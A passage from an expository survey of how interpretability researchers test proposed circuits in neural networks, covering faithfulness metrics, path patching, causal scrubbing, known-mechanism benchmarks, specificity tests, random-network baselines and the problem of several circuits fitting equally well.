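In the smallest MambaVision model, removing one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points, and the shuffled disturbance lowered it by almost the same amount. The average difference was between −0.044 and +0.016 points. The control can detect a real contribution, since removing some blocks of another classifier, DeiT-Small, lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled disturbance did. Removing all the MambaVision blocks of one type together lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of their single effects, far more than shuffled disturbances did. Researchers could apply the same control to a language model's heads.

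### Keeping only the top components

The opposite test keeps the proposed circuit and replaces everything outside it. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, define its score, faithfulness, as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where *m* is the logit difference, *C* is the circuit, *N* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the fully replaced model has −2, and the circuit has 3.4, then the faithfulness is 5.4/6, or 0.9.

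A set of components can pass the removal test but fail the test of keeping only that set. On IOI sentences, when the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names, the heads that denoising ranks highest are mostly those that write the answer. Removing them would hurt performance, but keeping only them would probably not be enough, because they would have no signal about which name to avoid.

Faithfulness also depends on how many components the researcher keeps. Arad and colleagues therefore measure it at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and calculate the area between the resulting curve and 1. A perfect score is 0. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75 and several gradient methods scored 0.03.

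A circuit that leaves out harmful heads, such as negative name mover 10.7, can have a larger logit difference than the full model. On a related measure, circuits that always matched the model would score about 1, but one method's circuits scored 2.43. These circuits are good at producing the right name but are poor descriptions of what GPT-2 small does.

### Does faithfulness choose the better circuit?

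When several circuits are available, researchers often report the one with the highest faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the most faithful circuit is the best one. They used four tasks in small language models: IOI, later-year, completing Python documentation and predicting acronyms. For each task, four automatic methods each produced up to 30 different circuits. All the circuits for a task were the same size, so no circuit had the advantage of being larger.

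Each circuit received two scores, each on a separate set of 100 prompts. Faithfulness measured how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. Behaviour measured how often the circuit gave the full model's answer (or, on the later-year task, a valid year) when activations from other prompts replaced everything outside it. A pair of circuits was misranked if the one with higher faithfulness had worse behaviour. The table shows the share of misranked pairs for each way of replacing the rest of the model when measuring faithfulness. The average loss in behaviour, in percentage points, is in brackets.

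| Method that found the circuits | Other prompts' activations | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP (learns which connections to keep) | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |
| EAP (one gradient) | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |

The first column makes the problem look worse than it is. A loss of one or two points is only one or two of the 100 test prompts, so some of these pairs might change order on a new test set. The two scores also measure different things, since a circuit can match the full model's probabilities more closely overall and still give a different answer on a few prompts.

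Some of the errors under zeros were much larger. When Geng and colleagues made candidates by swapping connections in and out of the published later-year circuit, faithfulness with zeros misranked 53.4% of pairs, more than the 50% expected by chance, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

However, the test of which circuit behaves better is itself an intervention. It always substitutes activations from other prompts, which puts a score based on setting activations to zero at a disadvantage. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers in this test without being the mechanism. Their results therefore show that faithfulness can rank a circuit higher even when it behaves worse in this particular test, but they don't show that it ranks a false mechanism above the true one.

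They blame the misranking on what they call context distortion, in which replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, disrupting some circuits more than others. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. In 96 pairs, at least one selection gave the circuit with better behaviour the higher faithfulness score. Some reversals could happen by chance in 50 attempts, but a reversal counted only if it also held on separate prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

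This is good evidence that the altered context contributes to the errors. It doesn't provide a better score, because the restored signals may give the circuit information it would not compute itself.

### Tracing single connections

Faithfulness tests a whole circuit, while path patching tests one connection in it. Suppose a researcher claims that S-inhibition head 8.6 works partly by sending name mover 9.9 a signal about which name to avoid. The researcher can test this in three steps.

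1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and store every head's output.
2. Run the clean prompt again, but let head 9.9 receive the corrupted output of head 8.6. Hold the other heads at their clean values, and record what head 9.9 now produces.
3. Run the clean prompt once more with that new output in head 9.9, let everything later respond, and measure the logit difference.

If noising head 8.6 in the ordinary way lowers the logit difference by 1.2 and this procedure lowers it by 0.7, the connection carries a large part of the effect. If the procedure doesn't change the logit difference, the claim fails, unless another connection carries the same signal and makes up for the loss.

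*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that path patching tests only whether a path matters, not what information it carries.

### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test claims about what information each component represents as well. The researcher writes down which variable each component is supposed to represent, then replaces the component's activation with one from another input that has the same value of that variable. If a component only detects whether a number is even, swapping in its activation from any other even number should leave the output unchanged.

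The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit pass on information other than the position of the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from a sentence with the same position but a different name, the logit difference halved. If the heads passed on only position, the swap would have left it unchanged.

A full causal scrub replaces the activation carried by every connection in the network. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), connections outside the proposed circuit receive activations from random inputs, while each connection inside it receives one from a random input that agrees on the relevant variable. The researcher applies this rule recursively from the output back to the input. Each path must be computed separately and the number of paths grows exponentially, so the method becomes impractical for complicated hypotheses, as *Towards Automated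 Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes.

Even an uninformative hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing. A hypothesis that every component carries the entire prompt can never fail, because the only equivalent input is the prompt itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three ways to test hypotheses about a mechanism. The strictest, full causal abstraction, also requires the hypothesis to predict how the output changes when a researcher sets a variable to a different value.

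### Models with a known mechanism

Researchers can also test a method on models whose mechanism they know because they built it in. Besides the Tracr models, they use InterpBench, a collection of small, partly synthetic transformers with specified circuits.

Geng and colleagues included ten InterpBench tasks, whose built-in circuits provide a standard that doesn't depend on their measure of behaviour. On one task, when activations were replaced with zeros, an altered circuit scored higher on faithfulness than the built-in one in about 72% of comparisons. Those altered circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, an altered circuit scored higher in about 1% of comparisons.

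Tests against known mechanisms also show that matching the full model's answers is only weak evidence that a circuit is the mechanism. On all ten tasks, the circuits from EAP-IG matched those answers at least as often, on average, as the built-in circuit did. On one task, 30 different circuits of the same size averaged 100% agreement with the full model. At most one of them can be identical to the built-in circuit, although many of the differences may involve connections that do nothing.

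Success on these models doesn't always carry over to ordinary ones. Arad and colleagues found that EAP with average activations recovered InterpBench circuits better than one version of EAP-IG (0.78 and 0.71, where higher is better and random selection scored 0.44). On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the same EAP method did much worse than that version of EAP-IG, with an error of 0.29 compared with 0.03. When Geng and colleagues used activations from other prompts, misranking was about half as common on InterpBench (8.7%) as in the pretrained models (18.0%). Artificial models may be easier, and most Tracr models have almost none of the interactions that distort rankings in GPT-2.

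### Are the components specific to the task?

Li and Subramani checked whether unrelated tasks also depend on the components that one task needs. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10% of components by a gradient-based score. Each task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half of its prompts. They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

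Their specificity gap for task *A* is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B$$

where Δ with subscript *A* and superscript *B* is the fall in accuracy on task *A* after they removed the circuit for task *B*. If removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 55, then the gap is 5 points. The table shows the average results for two gradient methods, first with heads and MLP layers as the components and then with single neurons.

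| | Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP layers, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit found in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent from prompt to prompt, and removing them usually hurt performance on the task more than removing random sets of the same size and mix of components. But removing another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much. By contrast, performance on a task depended much more on its own neurons than on those of other tasks, but few of the same neurons recurred across prompts.

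MLP layers account for much of the first result. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were heads, including one attention sink. In the two Gemma-2 models, MLP layers made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. The study therefore shows that whole MLP layers serve many tasks, but it provides less evidence about a ranking that contains only heads.

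The gap could also be small because the removal did too much damage. If removing a few shared MLP layers breaks the model, accuracy on every task will fall close to its minimum, so removing task-specific heads can't lower it much further. Li and Subramani partly addressed this by removing only the components that two circuits didn't share. For the addition circuit, this cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the other five circuits, it damaged unrelated tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more.

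### Comparison with random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their standard analysis tested many regions of the salmon's brain without correcting for chance, so it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks need a similar check. If a method also finds a convincing explanation in a network with random weights, its explanation of the trained network is weak evidence about what training produced.

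The paper proposes running the whole method on the trained network and on *B* randomised copies. With *T* for the score of the resulting explanation, such as a circuit's faithfulness, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}\{T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

The sum counts the random networks that score at least as well as the trained one. The calculation is the same as for random sets of heads, but it tests the method as well as the choice of components. For example, patching the whole residual stream at one layer would fail this test because its effect is 1 in any network.

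The paper applied the test to probes, using 100 random networks in each experiment. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but they did not clearly beat probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech clearly beat their random counterparts only in the middle layers. Much of the information was already in the words, and it passed through the random layers.

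The test is harder to apply to circuits because a random network can't do the IOI task, so the researcher has to decide what a circuit found in one should explain. The paper suggests less extreme alternatives, such as randomising one block or using a partly trained model, and each tests something different. A low p-value would show only that the circuit is better than those the method finds in such networks, not that it is the right one.

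*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) as the closest earlier work on circuits. The 2024 paper introduced statistical tests for three properties: whether the circuit preserves the model's performance, whether the model loses that performance when the circuit is removed, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Researchers had often judged these properties by looking at a score and deciding that it was high enough.

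### When several circuits pass

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits that perform the same task. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, this gave two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each chose the right name every time when zeros replaced everything else, and removing either one left the rest of the model performing at about chance. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections found in either. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46.

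Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit can be a valid account of how a model performs a task, but that researchers shouldn't call it *the* mechanism. Their results are still compatible with a common core. Twenty such circuits had only 11 connections in common, but a circuit of 11 shared connections still chose the right name more than 90% of the time. Circuits with low overlap can therefore still share the few connections that account for most of the performance, as the copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

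The core gives a reason to doubt that these circuits show how GPT-2 small normally works. Chen and colleagues reduced it to three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. This circuit still gave the right name 86.7% of the time. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally attends to Mary and lowers her logit. In the three-connection circuit, it receives the content it copies but none of the information that directs its attention, so it should attend equally to every earlier word. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower John's logit more and leave Mary ahead. If this explanation is right, the circuit favors the right name because it appears less often, and does so through a head that normally lowers that name's logit.

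Stricter tests leave fewer alternative circuits. When Chen and colleagues used another method, Edge Pruning, and required only the right name, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When they required the circuits to match the full model's probabilities for every token, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. Chen and colleagues think that matching the probabilities retains connections that have little to do with the task. Alternatively, requiring only the right name may allow circuits that get the answer in a way the model doesn't.

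*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny network to explain why tests can fail to distinguish between possible circuits. The network is an OR circuit in which components A and B both copy the input *X*, which is 0 or 1. The table shows what each possible circuit predicts when components outside it are set to 0.

| Circuit | Output when *X* = 1 | Output when *X* = 0 | Output when *X* = 0 and a researcher sets A to 1 |
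|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful on ordinary inputs, so faithfulness on those inputs can't distinguish them. Statisticians call the choice between them non-identifiable, because more data from the same test would never settle it. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally small. Two new interventions do settle it. Setting A to 1 rules out B alone, and setting B to 1 rules out A alone, which leaves the circuit with both components. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

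Researchers disagree about what to do when several candidate explanations remain. Realists hold that the network implements one particular algorithm, so they recommend finding tests that single it out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view, in which an explanation is a simplified model that is useful for certain purposes, and recommends reporting all the explanations that fit. The two views partly agree, since a realist also needs evidence that rules out the alternatives before calling one circuit the mechanism.

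A third answer is to choose between explanations by their other qualities. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research groups gave apparently valid but incompatible accounts of the same model. It recommends preferring explanations that are simple, that are hard to adjust after a failed prediction, and that predict new observations. Testing new predictions adds evidence, because two circuits that give the same results on every IOI sentence tested so far may give different ones on a new template or under a new intervention. Simplicity is only a preference, and in the two-component network it would favour A alone or B alone over the circuit that describes the network correctly.
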